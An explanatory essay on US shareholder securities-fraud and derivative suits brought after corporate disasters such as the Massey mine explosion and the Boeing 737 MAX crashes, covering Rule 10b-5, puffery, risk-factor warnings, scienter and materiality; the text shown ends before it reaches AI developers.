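# Shareholder suits over harm to the public, and what they could do about AI developers

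## How harm to the public becomes a shareholder's claim

When a company injures the public, through an explosion, a toxic leak or a dangerous drug, the people it has hurt can sue for their injuries. In the United States, its shareholders often sue too, claiming that they or the company lost money because the company misled them about the danger or its directors failed to guard against it. Such suits have followed oil spills, car defects and harassment scandals, and investors have begun to file them over artificial intelligence. The law comes mostly from two federal statutes of 1933 and 1934 on the sale of securities, and from the corporate law of Delaware, the state where most large American companies incorporate.

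On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine belonged to a subsidiary of Massey Energy, whose shares fell from $54.69 to $48.45 the next day. By late July the company had lost more than $3 billion in market value, according to Labaton, the law firm that led the investors' case. On April 29 a county pension fund sued Massey and several of its executives and directors on behalf of people who had bought the shares. For years Massey had told investors that it put safety first, and the buyers said they had overpaid because they believed it. In the same weeks other shareholders sued the directors and officers in West Virginia and Delaware, accusing them of letting the company flout mine-safety law.

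### Two kinds of claim

The pension fund's suit was a securities class action, in which one or a few investors sue on behalf of everyone who bought the shares in a given period to recover those buyers' own losses. Only people who traded after the deception began can claim, so lawyers look for the earliest misleading statement. In the Massey case, the first complaint covered purchases from October 2009, and a second, filed in May 2010, went back to February 2008. The combined case covered February 2008 to July 27, 2010.

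The company usually pays the claim out of its insurance and its own funds. Langevoort (2018), in *Disasters and Disclosures*, points out that the money therefore comes from all the current shareholders, who are victims of the catastrophe too. Those who bought before the deception began do worst, because they bear the fall in the share price and then help to pay the people who bought later.

The suits against Massey's directors and officers were derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf because the people who would normally decide whether it should sue are often the ones accused. The Massey shareholders wanted the directors and officers to repay the company for the fines, judgments and other costs that the explosion would bring. Any recovery goes to the company, and the shareholder who sued gains only through any resulting rise in the value of their shares.

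Because the claim is the company's property, it can be sold with the company. Another coal producer, Alpha Natural Resources, bought Massey in 2011. In 2017, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the derivative claim in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, although it thought the claim was otherwise viable. Alpha now owned the claim, and the former shareholders had lost their standing to pursue it.

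The miners' families were not parties to either kind of suit and would have received no money from either. Injured people have to bring their own claims, and they usually bring them first. John C. Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, calls the securities class action that follows the "caboose" in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Securities Litigation in 2017* (2018). Langevoort also notes the uncomfortable possibility that the risky business was meant to profit the shareholders, while the other victims were only bystanders.

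Lawyers call this sort of securities class action an event-driven suit, meaning one that follows a disaster or scandal whose direct victims are mostly not shareholders. Coffee credits the term to Kevin LaCroix, who writes The D&O Diary (2017), a blog on the liability of directors and officers, but LaCroix's post used the terms "event-based" and "incident-driven". The post was about a suit that a shareholder filed in New York against Arconic, which made the cladding on Grenfell Tower in London, a month after the fire there. LaCroix added that such suits were not new.

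Deciding which suits are event-driven takes some judgment. Strauss (2022), in *Is Everything Securities Fraud?*, sorted 399 securities class actions from 2010 to 2015 by who had suffered most directly. A company that misstates a drug's chance of regulatory approval mainly harms its investors, since no patient is yet taking the drug, while one that hides the side effects of a drug already on sale mainly harms patients. By that test, 66 of the suits (16.5 percent) were event-driven.

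Coffee attributed the growth of these cases to newer law firms, which file them quickly because established firms with ties to the big pension funds win control of the accounting-fraud cases. Strauss, however, found that institutional investors, particularly pension funds, and the leading plaintiffs' firms brought most of the event-driven suits. That sample ends in 2015, before the surge Coffee was describing, so both may be right about the years they covered. Massey fits Strauss's finding, since pension funds were on the plaintiffs' side from the first day.

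### What the investors must prove

Most event-driven suits rest on Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against fraud in buying or selling securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, wrote it under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Nothing in its text mentions private suits, but the Supreme Court has long held that investors may bring them. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, in *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* (2012), gave the standard list of six elements. Its first item has two parts, which makes seven things to prove:

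- False or misleading statement: the company said something untrue, or told a half-truth, which misleads by what it leaves out.
- Materiality: a reasonable investor would probably have thought the fact important in deciding whether to trade.
- Scienter: the speaker intended to deceive, or was severely reckless about the truth.
- Link to a trade: the deception had a connection with the purchase or sale of a security.
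- Reliance: the investor traded on the strength of the statement, or of a price that the statement had distorted.
- Loss: the investor ended up poorer.
- Loss causation: the loss came from the misstatement, and not from something else such as a fall in the whole market.

Massey's investors had to prove that its statements about safety deceived them, and its record in the mines mattered as evidence of that. They did not have to prove that the company caused the explosion, because causing a disaster is not an element of a Rule 10b-5 claim. So a company can be grossly careless with people's lives and owe its investors nothing under the rule if it never said anything that its carelessness made false or misleading.

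### From complaint to settlement

A suit begins with a complaint, often a hasty one, and sometimes several law firms file competing versions. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 presumes that the investor with the largest loss should lead the suit. In January 2011 the judge merged two Massey suits and appointed a Massachusetts public pension fund, which managed more than $41 billion, to lead them. Two months later the fund filed a new 170-page complaint.

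The defendants then move to dismiss. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. In most civil cases a plausible account is enough, but the 1995 act requires the complaint to identify each misleading statement, explain why it misled, and state particular facts that raise a "strong inference" of scienter. The act also generally suspends discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents, until the judge rules. Investors therefore have to show what executives knew before they can read the executives' emails, and a large share of suits end at this stage.

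A public disaster lowers the hurdle, because others have already gathered evidence. Massey's investors drew on the mine regulator's citations, miners' testimony to Congress, and the company's own admission in September 2010 that it had understated its injury rates. The judge also allowed them some early discovery. Massey argued that its statements were too general to deceive a market that could look up its record on the regulator's website, and it also challenged the investors' case on scienter, reliance and loss causation. In March 2012 the judge refused to dismiss the suit.

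Based on Strauss's data, Cooley PubCo, a law firm's blog on company disclosure, reports that nearly 90 percent of event-driven complaints cited a government investigation. It also reports that judges dismissed 36 percent of event-driven suits, compared with 55 percent of the others.

Next the plaintiffs ask the judge to certify the class, which would let them sue on behalf of all the buyers. The need to prove reliance would once have blocked this, since thousands of investors read different things and traded for different reasons. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) the Supreme Court accepted a way around this problem, known as fraud on the market. In an efficient market the share price reflects a company's public statements, so a court may presume that everyone who bought at that price relied on those statements, including people who never saw them. *Event-Driven Suits and the Rethinking of Securities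 Litigation* (Fox and Mitts, 2022) identifies this doctrine as the foundation of event-driven suits. The company can still try to rebut the presumption by showing that its statements did not affect the price.

A suit that survives the motion to dismiss usually settles. The company faces discovery, heavy defence costs and a possible judgment covering every affected share that investors bought over months or years. The plaintiffs' lawyers also have reason to compromise, because they normally collect a fee only if the class recovers, and a jury or an appeal court might find that something else caused the loss. The judge has to approve the terms as fair, but very few cases reach trial, so a court seldom decides whether the company committed fraud. For this reason, Strauss warns against treating a large settlement as proof that the claim was good. Investors in the Massey case received $265 million,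 according to *In re Massey Energy Co. Sec. Litig*, a page by Robbins Geller, one of the plaintiffs' firms.

### Claims over share offerings

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 gives investors an easier claim, but it covers only public offerings. To sell shares to the public, a company files a registration statement that describes its business and its risks. If the statement contains a material error or omission, people who bought shares issued under it can sue, and the company is liable even if nobody there knew of the mistake. Buyers ordinarily do not have to show that they relied on the statement, and the defendants must prove that something else caused the share price to fall. Directors and the banks that underwrote the offering are also liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care.

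Langevoort calls Section 11 more plaintiff-friendly than the 1934 act's fraud provision, but says it is used less often because companies sell new shares only from time to time. Of Strauss's 399 suits, 373 included a claim under the fraud provision and 48 included one under Section 11. To use Section 11, investors who bought on the open market must also show that their shares came from the offering, which may be impossible once older shares trade alongside the new ones. The Massey investors, who had bought on the open market, did not use Section 11.

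### What public enforcers can bring

The SEC can enforce Rule 10b-5 itself, and it does not have to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money because of it. A separate provision of the 1933 act lets it sue over some merely negligent misstatements. It can seek penalties, the surrender of profits, and orders barring executives from running public companies. The money may go to investors or to the Treasury, but the SEC cannot compensate a miner's family.

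States have their own securities laws, called blue sky laws, which their attorneys general can enforce. New York's Martin Act of 1921 is the strongest. It lets the attorney general bring a civil fraud case without proving intent or reliance. *Are Securities Laws Effective Against Climate Change?* (Chumley, 2020) describes the best-known attempt to use such powers in response to a public harm. In October 2018 the New York attorney general sued Exxon Mobil, alleging that it told investors it was allowing for a higher future cost of climate regulation than it used internally. Exxon won at trial in December 2019.

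### Why the claim goes through the shareholders

The state's case against Exxon came after more direct claims had struggled for years. Cities and other plaintiffs had sued oil companies for public nuisance, the common-law claim for harm to a community. In 2018 a federal judge in New York dismissed one of these suits, ruling that the Clean Air Act had displaced it, and other judges have treated climate policy as a matter for the elected branches. Cowan (2021) argues in *Time for Plan(et) B?* that plaintiffs then turned to securities law because fraud on investors can be easier to prove than the underlying harm, more people are entitled to sue, and a company's statements to investors have less free-speech protection than most of its other speech. Cowan considers investor protection a pretext in these cases.

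That charge fits an attorney general with a climate policy better than it fits a pension fund whose shares fell. The fund may care about mine safety only because it affects the share price, and its lawyers expect a fee.

Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist and former corporate lawyer and investment banker, gave the practice its slogan when he wrote in May 2017 that "every crime is also securities fraud", a line Strauss quotes at the head of the article. By June 2019 the slogan had become "everything is securities fraud". Cooley PubCo quotes the examples that went with it: global warming, harassment by executives, data breaches and the mistreatment of killer whales. The slogan's serious point is that punishing a company for deceiving its investors is often easier than regulating what it did. In *Privates Are the New Securities Fraud* (2025), Levine also applies the phrase to suits for breach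 of directors' duties, so it now covers both of the claims that followed the Massey explosion.

In a May 2021 interview with CAFE, a podcast producer, Levine gave the example of a jewellery company accused of tolerating widespread sexual harassment. Its shareholders had already collected a large settlement while the women's own case was still dragging on, partly because the shareholders could more easily be certified as a class. They had all suffered the same fall in the same shares, but each woman's experience was different, so a court could doubt whether one of them could represent the rest. Levine thought it strange that shareholder fraud suits might be the main deterrent to harassment, but was not sure that abolishing them would leave anyone better off.

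## What the company said, and what its executives knew

Forty-seven pages of the Massey investors' complaint list what the company and its directors had told the market in press releases, annual reports and conference talks. A Rule 10b-5 suit needs such a list because the investors are suing over the company's words.

The statements that investors sue over may have little to do with how the harm came about. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 with 189 people on board and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. The investors' suit is about what Boeing said after the first crash. According to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Investors Gain Class Status in 737 MAX Safety Suit* (2026), the class covers purchases from November 7, 2018, to October 18, 2019.

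To get such a case dismissed, a company usually argues that it said nothing on the subject, or nothing definite, or that it only gave a warning, an opinion or a forecast. If that fails, it argues that nobody in charge knew the statement was wrong.

### Silence and half-truths

Event-driven suits often start from something the company did not disclose. Strauss describes the usual argument, which is that managers should have disclosed the underlying facts and that investors lost money because the managers did not. In 2024, the Supreme Court narrowed that argument in a case about ships' fuel.

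A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure ran terminals that stored bulk liquids, including a heavy fuel oil containing close to 3 percent sulphur. In 2016 the UN's shipping body adopted a rule capping sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5 percent by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that its customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its shares fell 41 percent. An investor, Moab Partners, sued. Moab relied on Item 303, an SEC rule that requires companies to disclose known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their income, and argued that leaving out required information was enough to support a claim.

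In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that pure omissions do not violate Rule 10b-5(b). The rule forbids untrue statements and the omission of facts necessary to make the "statements made" not misleading. The Court reasoned that a judge must know which statement is at issue before asking whether an omission made it misleading. A pure omission is silence in circumstances that give it no special meaning. The rule does cover half-truths, which are accurate as far as they go but lack a critical qualification. Justice Sotomayor's opinion compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert.

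The Court contrasted Rule 10b-5(b) with Section 11, which makes a company liable for leaving a material fact "required to be stated" out of a registration statement. Neither the rule nor the statute behind it has that language. Moab objected that companies would have broad immunity for fraudulently hiding what Congress and the SEC had told them to disclose. The Court answered that investors could still sue when the missing information turned a statement into a half-truth, and that the SEC could still enforce its own rules. It did not decide how to tell when a statement has become a half-truth, or whether the parts of Rule 10b-5 that forbid fraudulent schemes cover silence.

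Large companies make so many public statements that investors can often find one on the subject. But after *Macquarie*, investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) when a company with a terrible safety record never mentions safety, even if an SEC rule required it to. Within four months of the Upper Big Branch explosion, for example, Congress required listed mine operators to report their safety citations and deaths in their periodic SEC filings. An operator that left this information out could face action by the SEC, while one that knowingly published false figures could also be sued by its investors.

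Investors' lawyers therefore try to tie each hidden fact to something the company said about the same subject. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia had reasoned this way twelve years earlier in the Massey case. It accepted that a company has no general duty to disclose everything material. But Massey had repeatedly offered investors one figure, its injury rate, as the measure of its safety, and the court held that Massey therefore owed them a balanced view of its safety record.

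A statement can be literally accurate and still be a half-truth. In January 2019 a mining-waste dam at Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC (2022) sued the dam's owner, the iron-ore producer Vale, whose securities also traded in New York. Vale had told investors that 100 percent of its dams were certified to be in stable condition. According to the SEC, the certificates existed, but Vale had manipulated safety audits from 2016 onwards and obtained many of the certificates by fraud. Investors who didn't know that would have taken the statement as evidence that the dams were safe.

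### Reassurance too vague to count

In law, "puffery" is praise or reassurance too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, and courts do not treat it as material. Most large companies publish a lot of it about safety, ethics and the law.

The leading recent decision concerns Cigna, a health insurer that bought a Medicare business called HealthSpring for $3.8 billion in 2012. Between April 2014 and December 2015, the federal agency that runs Medicare sent Cigna more than 75 notices of rule-breaking. In January 2016 the agency barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers, and its shares fell from $140.13 to $135.85 over four days. Investors cited Cigna's statements that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the law and expected to keep spending significant resources on compliance. They also cited its code of ethics, in which executives wrote of the importance of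 integrity.

In *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit. Judge José Cabranes called it a "creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud". The court considered the code of ethics a textbook example of puffery. It found the passages about compliance a little more concrete, but Cigna had also acknowledged that the Medicare rules were numerous, complex and always changing, so a reasonable investor would have read the passages as cautious.

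Cabranes compared these passages with one from *Meyer v. Jinkosolar* (2014), in which the same court had let an investor suit go ahead. Jinkosolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels, had said in its prospectus that it had installed pollution treatment equipment, that its environmental teams were on duty 24 hours a day, and that the authorities had imposed no penalties on it. Investors said that these controls were already failing to prevent serious pollution when the company sold them its shares. Such a detailed description gives buyers reason to believe that the equipment works.

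Massey's statements resembled Jinkosolar's more than Cigna's. After a fire at another of its mines killed two men in 2006, the company spent the following years trying to restore its reputation. In September 2007 its chief executive, Don Blankenship, told an investors' conference that Massey had "a better safety performance than the industry" and safety programmes that "far exceed the law". The company also reported that its rate of injuries that made a miner miss at least one day of work fell from 2.05 in 2007 to 1.93 in 2008 and 1.67 in 2009. In September 2010, five months after the explosion, it corrected the figures to 2.63, 2.52 and 2.33, raising the 2009 rate by 40 percent.

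Massey blamed lapses in its reporting procedures. But miners told Congress that injured men faced dismissal if they asked for the paperwork, and that the company paid them to sit in the bathhouse instead. Blankenship's pay included a bonus for reducing lost-time injuries.

The judge readily accepted that the reported injury rates were wrong, since Massey had admitted it. Massey said that its broader claims, such as being an industry leader in safety, were puffery. The judge disagreed because a court could determine whether those claims were true. They described past achievements and current goals, and Massey had linked them to its profits by telling investors that a safe mine was a profitable one. The complaint disputed the claims by alleging that Massey had the worst fatality rate in the country and that its large mines had more than the average share of serious citations.

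She ruled on the safety claims as a group, without separating the slogans from the comparisons. A slogan like "safety is Massey's job one every day" is hard to tell apart from Cigna's code of ethics, and a New York court after *Singh* might well have thrown it out if it had stood alone. It survived in West Virginia alongside figures and rankings that anyone could check.

Massey's argument that investors could have checked the regulator's website did not succeed either. The judge would not consider Massey's screenshots of the site. The search function they showed had not been available in that form when the investors bought, and whether an ordinary investor would have used the site was a question for later in the case. The website could not have shown every violation in any case. According to the complaint, guards at Upper Big Branch warned the mine by radio or telephone when an inspector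 arrived, so that the miners could hide violations. The regulator concluded in its final report on the disaster that managers had also kept two sets of inspection books, one of them cleaned up for the inspectors (Insurance Journal, 2012).

Statements in a code of conduct can still support a claim after *Singh*. Signet Jewelers, the jewellery company in Levine's example, argued that *Singh* required a judge in New York to dismiss claims based on the protections against harassment described in its codes. Judge Colleen McMahon refused, reasoning that *Singh* had not changed the law of materiality. Pomerantz's *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud* cites this ruling to argue that defence lawyers have overstated the effect of *Singh*. Pomerantz represents investors and so has an interest in that reading, but the two decisions are consistent,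 because Cigna had said that integrity mattered, whereas Signet had described protections that, according to investors, its employees did not have.

The content of a company's statement matters much more than where it appears. Some of Massey's claims appeared in a report on social responsibility, and the SEC took several of Vale's from its sustainability reports. Vale said in those reports that it followed the "strictest international practices" in judging the safety of its dams, but according to the SEC, it had known for years that the Brumadinho dam fell short of international standards. An engineer can check whether a dam meets published standards, even though "strictest" sounds like advertising.

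### Warnings about things that have already happened

Companies must list the main risks to their business in their annual reports, in a section headed "risk factors". The section protects the company, because an investor who was warned of a danger has little reason to complain when it happens. But a company can get into trouble if it describes something as a possibility when it knows it has already happened.

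Massey had written that violations "occur from time to time" even with its substantial efforts to comply. In 2009 the regulator issued more than 500 citations at Upper Big Branch alone and shut down parts of the mine 54 times. The judge found the phrase inconsistent on its face with those numbers. She accepted that investors in a mining company expect some violations, but thought they could not have understood the risk at Massey, because it disclosed nothing else about its compliance.

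The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and its neighbours, has gone furthest on this point. In March 2018 engineers at Google found a fault in its social network, Google+, that had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users to outside developers. Investors alleged that Google's legal and policy staff warned senior executives in a memo that disclosure would attract regulators, and that Google then decided to say nothing. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned in its annual report that privacy failures could damage its reputation and business. In its quarterly reports of April and July 2018 it told investors that the risks listed there had not materially changed. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the fault that October, and the shares fell.

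In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed the suit against Alphabet to proceed. The judges held that describing a risk as only a possibility can mislead investors if it has already happened. But they upheld the dismissal of claims based on the company's general assurances about privacy. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The Ninth Circuit went further in 2023, in a case against Facebook. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook learned of this in 2015. In its annual report for 2016, it warned that improper access to users' data could lead to misuse of the data and harm its business. Facebook argued that the warning was accurate because the harm to its business came only in 2018, when newspapers revealed the scale of the affair. The court held, two to one, that the warning was misleading because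 Facebook had presented the misuse of data as hypothetical when it had already happened. Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented, arguing that the warning was about harm to the business, which had not yet occurred.

The two sides disagree about what readers take "could" to mean in a warning. On one side, a host who tells guests that his dog might bite, after watching it bite someone that morning, has misled them. On the other, everyone knows that large companies face attempted intrusions every day, so nobody who reads that an intrusion could hurt profits concludes that there has never been one. If every warning implies that the event has never happened, companies will overwhelm readers with lists of old incidents. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Ohio, had taken roughly Facebook's view in a 2015 case against Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC, over contaminated chicken in China. It reasoned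 that warnings are about the future and that investors do not read them as reports on the present.

The Supreme Court agreed to resolve the question and heard argument in *Facebook v. Amalgamated Bank* on November 6, 2024. On November 22 it dismissed the case in one sentence, saying it should not have taken it. The Ninth Circuit's rule therefore binds courts in the western states, and other courts remain free to differ. A company revising its risk factors after an incident can easily avoid the problem by mentioning the incident.

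### Opinions and forecasts

"We believe our mines comply with the law" is harder to challenge in court than "our mines comply with the law". The Supreme Court explained why in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The government later sued it for taking kickbacks, and investors sued under Section 11.

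The Court held that an honest opinion is not an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion is untrue if the speaker does not hold it, or if it contains a false fact, as in "we believe our pumps are safe because we test them weekly" when nobody tests them. An honest opinion can also mislead by omission, because a reasonable investor assumes that the speaker has a proper basis for it. Justice Kagan, who wrote for the Court, gave the example of a company that declares its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer, against its lawyers' advice, or while knowing that the federal government takes the opposite view. The company need not mention every fact that weighs against its opinion, such as the doubts of one junior lawyer. Although the case arose under Section 11, several appeals courts have applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

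In the 1995 act that raised the standard for complaints, Congress also protected predictions about income, plans and future performance. A company is not liable in a private suit if it identified the prediction as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about the particular things that might make it wrong. Even without the warnings, investors lose unless they prove that the speaker actually knew the prediction was false, not merely that the speaker was reckless.

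The protection does not apply to initial public offerings, suits by the SEC, or statements about the present. The last exception mattered in Massey's case because its claims described its record. A company that says "We expect to have no serious accidents next year" is making a forecast. If it adds "because we have fixed the ventilation," it is also stating a fact about the ventilation, and most courts would examine that part separately.

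Judges disagree about whether the protection covers a speaker who knows that a forecast is false but surrounds it with warnings. A speaker needs to satisfy only one of the protection's two branches, so on a literal reading the warnings are enough. Some courts avoid this result by holding that a warning is not "meaningful" if it describes as a possibility something the company knows has happened. The Facebook case involved the same issue.

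### What the executives had to know

Investors who have found a false statement still have to show scienter. The court in the Massey case said that its lesser form, severe recklessness, requires a danger of misleading investors that the defendant either knew about or must have known about because it was so obvious, so carelessness is not enough. The Supreme Court has assumed that recklessness suffices but has never had to decide the question.

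The test is whether the executives knew the statement was misleading when they made it, not whether they foresaw the disaster. Vale's managers may have sincerely believed that the dam would hold, but that would not have excused them for telling investors about a certificate they knew was worthless.

The Supreme Court explained the 1995 act's "strong inference" test in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), a suit by investors who said that the head of a telecoms-equipment maker had lied about demand for its products. The judge considers the facts alleged in the complaint together, rather than one by one, along with any innocent explanations they allow. The complaint survives if a reasonable person would find the inference of fraud cogent and at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Justice Scalia, who agreed with the result, would have required fraud to be the more likely explanation.

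In the Massey case, the company announced its injury rates every quarter for three years while its executives and directors were receiving reports of repeated violations. The judge called it plausible that clerks had miscounted and the executives had trusted the figures. But on these facts she thought it more likely that the executives and directors had promoted a number they knew to be a poor guide to the safety of the mines.

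Her strongest evidence came from the aftermath of the 2006 fire. To settle an earlier derivative suit, Massey had agreed that a committee of its board would receive regular reports on accidents and on compliance with mine-safety law. Eight of the defendants sat on that committee during the period in question, so they could not easily claim ignorance of information that the settlement required the company to send them. The judge also took into account that eighteen directors and senior executives had invoked their right not to answer investigators' questions.

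The officers had asked her to examine what each defendant knew and when, but she did not, and a stricter court might have dismissed some of them. Other courts, including the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, generally refuse to infer that executives knew something merely because of their position.

In May 2015, a corroded pipeline owned by Plains All American Pipeline, a Texas company, burst near Santa Barbara and spilled oil into the Pacific. Investors alleged that the company had misled them about the pipeline's condition. A federal judge in Houston dismissed their complaint in March 2017 and gave them until May to revise it (*City of Birmingham Firemen's and Policemen's Supplemental Pension System v. Plains*, S.D. Tex. 2017), but the revised complaint also failed.

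While the appeal was pending, a California jury convicted Plains of crimes over the spill. Days later, the company was asking the appeals court to uphold the dismissal (Law360, *Plains Investors Can't Show They Were Misled, 5th Circ. Hears*). The court upheld it in July 2019. The company's optimistic and "aspirational" statements about the pipeline were not enough to revive the suit (Rodriguez, 2019, *5th Circ. Won't Revive Investors' Suit Over Calif. Oil Spill*). The court found that the investors had not adequately alleged a misstatement or scienter (A&O Shearman, 2019, *Fifth Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Action Against Pipeline Operator*).

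The jury and the appeals court may both have been right, because they were answering different questions. The jury judged how Plains had maintained its pipeline, while the investors had to show that the people who spoke to the market about the pipeline knew they were misdescribing it. The investors had also sued the banks that underwrote Plains's offerings, but even under Section 11 they would have needed a misstatement or omission, so that claim could fail too.

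This way of testing knowledge makes executives easier to sue if they commission inspections and read the results, because doing so creates evidence that investors can use against them. Executives who ask no questions are harder to sue. The severe recklessness standard is meant to cover people who avoid learning about problems, but outsiders can seldom show that anyone did so.

The SEC has an easier route than private investors because it can bring charges based on negligence. Vale vowed to fight the agency's suit but settled after 11 months for $55.9 million, without admitting or denying wrongdoing. Bloomberg Law's *Vale to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle SEC Suit Tied to Dam Safety* (2023) reports that the SEC agreed not to oppose the dismissal of its allegations of intentional fraud. In September 2022, Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million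 to settle the SEC's charges that they had negligently misled investors about the 737 MAX, also without admitting wrongdoing. Private investors cannot sue for negligence under Rule 10b-5, so the ones suing Boeing had to keep arguing about what Muilenburg knew.

### The Boeing suits

Investigators traced both crashes to an automatic flight-control system that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor gave a false reading. A month after the first crash, Boeing assured the public that the 737 MAX was as safe as any aircraft that had ever flown. According to the SEC, Boeing had already decided that the system posed a safety problem and had begun to redesign it.

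The main securities class action against Boeing began in Illinois in 2019, with the Mississippi public employees' pension fund as lead plaintiff. In *In re The Boeing Company Aircraft Securities Litigation* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the first full complaint but let the investors file a new one. They added detail, and in September 2024 a different judge, Franklin Valderrama, allowed part of the case to proceed. According to A&O Shearman's *Illinois District Court Narrows Claims In Putative Class Action Against Airplane Manufacturer* (2024), he found that the investors had adequately alleged that some of the statements were false, but had not done so for others.

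On scienter, the investors had an allegation that the Plains investors lacked. They alleged that Muilenburg, who was giving the assurances, knew of messages involving Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot. The messages suggested that regulators had not received important information about the flight-control system when they approved the aircraft. When the *New York Times* published some of them on October 18, 2019, Boeing's shares fell 6.8 percent, or about $25.

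In March 2026 Judge Valderrama certified the class, but he ended its period on the day of that article rather than in December 2019, the date the investors had asked for. Willkie (2026), a law firm that filed a brief on Boeing's side, puts the plaintiffs' claimed damages at more than $15 billion. In May the Seventh Circuit, which hears appeals from Illinois, agreed to review the certification (Bloomberg Law, *Boeing Wins Review of Investor Class Status in 737 Max Lawsuit*, 2026).

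A group of investment funds had meanwhile sued separately in the same court over 341 statements by Boeing and four former executives. The statements ran from the first crash to January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois rejected the claims over most of them in *College Retirement Equities Fund v. The Boeing Company* (2026). Chiem (2026), in *Boeing Must Face Trimmed 737 Max Securities Fraud Suit*, reported that the funds could pursue claims over certain statements made after the two crashes, but none of their claims about the panel.

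Another class action, led by Rhode Island's treasurer, concerns only the MAX 9 panel blowout. Its investors accuse Boeing of putting profit ahead of safety while overstating its commitment to safe aircraft. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Virginia, decertified the class on July 20, 2026, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026). The ruling concerned how damages would be calculated, not whether Boeing told the truth. Jones Day's *Fourth Circuit Reverses Class Certification in Boeing Securities Fraud Case* (2026) explains that the investors' expert had offered only a "menu of options", when the law requires a specific method that fits the theory of the case. The investors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that its decision would upend class actions in the region, according to Mealey's *Investors Ask 4th Circuit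 To Reconsider Boeing Class Certification Decision* (2026).

### Some invented statements

Suppose a chemical company has nine storage tanks. Its chief executive has read an engineer's report that two are badly corroded, and one of those two leaked last spring. The public knows none of this. The table gives the likely result under Rule 10b-5 for various things the company might tell investors, assuming the facts are material and the share price falls when the facts come out.

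| What the company tells investors | Likely actionable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its tanks | No | This is a pure omission. The SEC could still act if one of its rules required disclosure. |
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do." | No | This is puffery, unless more specific claims surround it. |
| "We inspect every tank twice a year, and all nine are sound." | Yes | Anyone with the inspection records can check it, and the chief executive knew that it was false. |
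| "All nine tanks hold a current safety certificate." (The company hid the engineer's report from the certifier.) | Yes | It is literally true, but it misleads without the story behind the certificates. |
| "A leak from one of our tanks could harm our business." | Yes in the Ninth Circuit, uncertain elsewhere | The company presents as hypothetical something that has happened. |
| "We believe our tanks comply with the law." (Its lawyers have advised that two do not.) | Yes | Investors would assume that the opinion did not contradict the company's own legal advice. |
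| "We expect no interruption to production next year," with a specific warning that two corroded tanks may have to close | No | The statute protects a forecast that comes with meaningful warnings. |
| "Our injury rate fell again this year." (A site manager hid injuries, and no executive had reason to suspect it.) | No | The statement is false, but there is no scienter. In a registration statement it could support a Section 11 claim. |

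## Whether investors would have cared

Investors cannot recover damages for an executive's lie about a danger to the public unless the lie was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor.

### The legal test

The Supreme Court set the standard in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries had bought about a third of TSC and wanted the rest. A TSC shareholder complained that the document asking for shareholders' votes had left out facts about National's influence over the company. The appeals court had asked whether a reasonable shareholder *might* consider those facts important. Justice Thurgood Marshall thought this too low a bar, because companies afraid of liability would overwhelm their shareholders with trivial information. The Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important, meaning that it would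 significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

*Basic v. Levinson*, the 1988 decision behind the fraud-on-the-market presumption, also extended this standard to Rule 10b-5 and to events that may never happen. Basic publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger, then merged. People who had sold their shares after the first denial sued. Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court rejected any fixed cutoff and told judges to weigh both the probability of the event and its magnitude for the company. A merger is such a large event for a small company that investors may want to know about talks that could easily fail.

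The same weighing applies to a dam that might burst or a reactor that might leak, but magnitude is measured by the effect on the company. The deaths an explosion would cause matter only through what they would cost the company in damages, fines, lost customers and closed plants. Courts treat the reasonable investor as an objective standard, like the "reasonable man" of negligence law, and they generally assume that this investor wants a financial return. A danger is not material just because a shareholder would have been horrified by it and sold their shares.

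### A one-in-200 accident

Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a plant with a 0.5 percent chance of a serious accident. The accident would cost the company $10 billion in fines, repairs and lost business. It would also do $60 billion of harm to the public that the company would not have to pay for. The company's expected loss, the cost multiplied by its probability, is $50 million, or 0.05 percent of its value. The public's expected loss is $300 million, six times as much.

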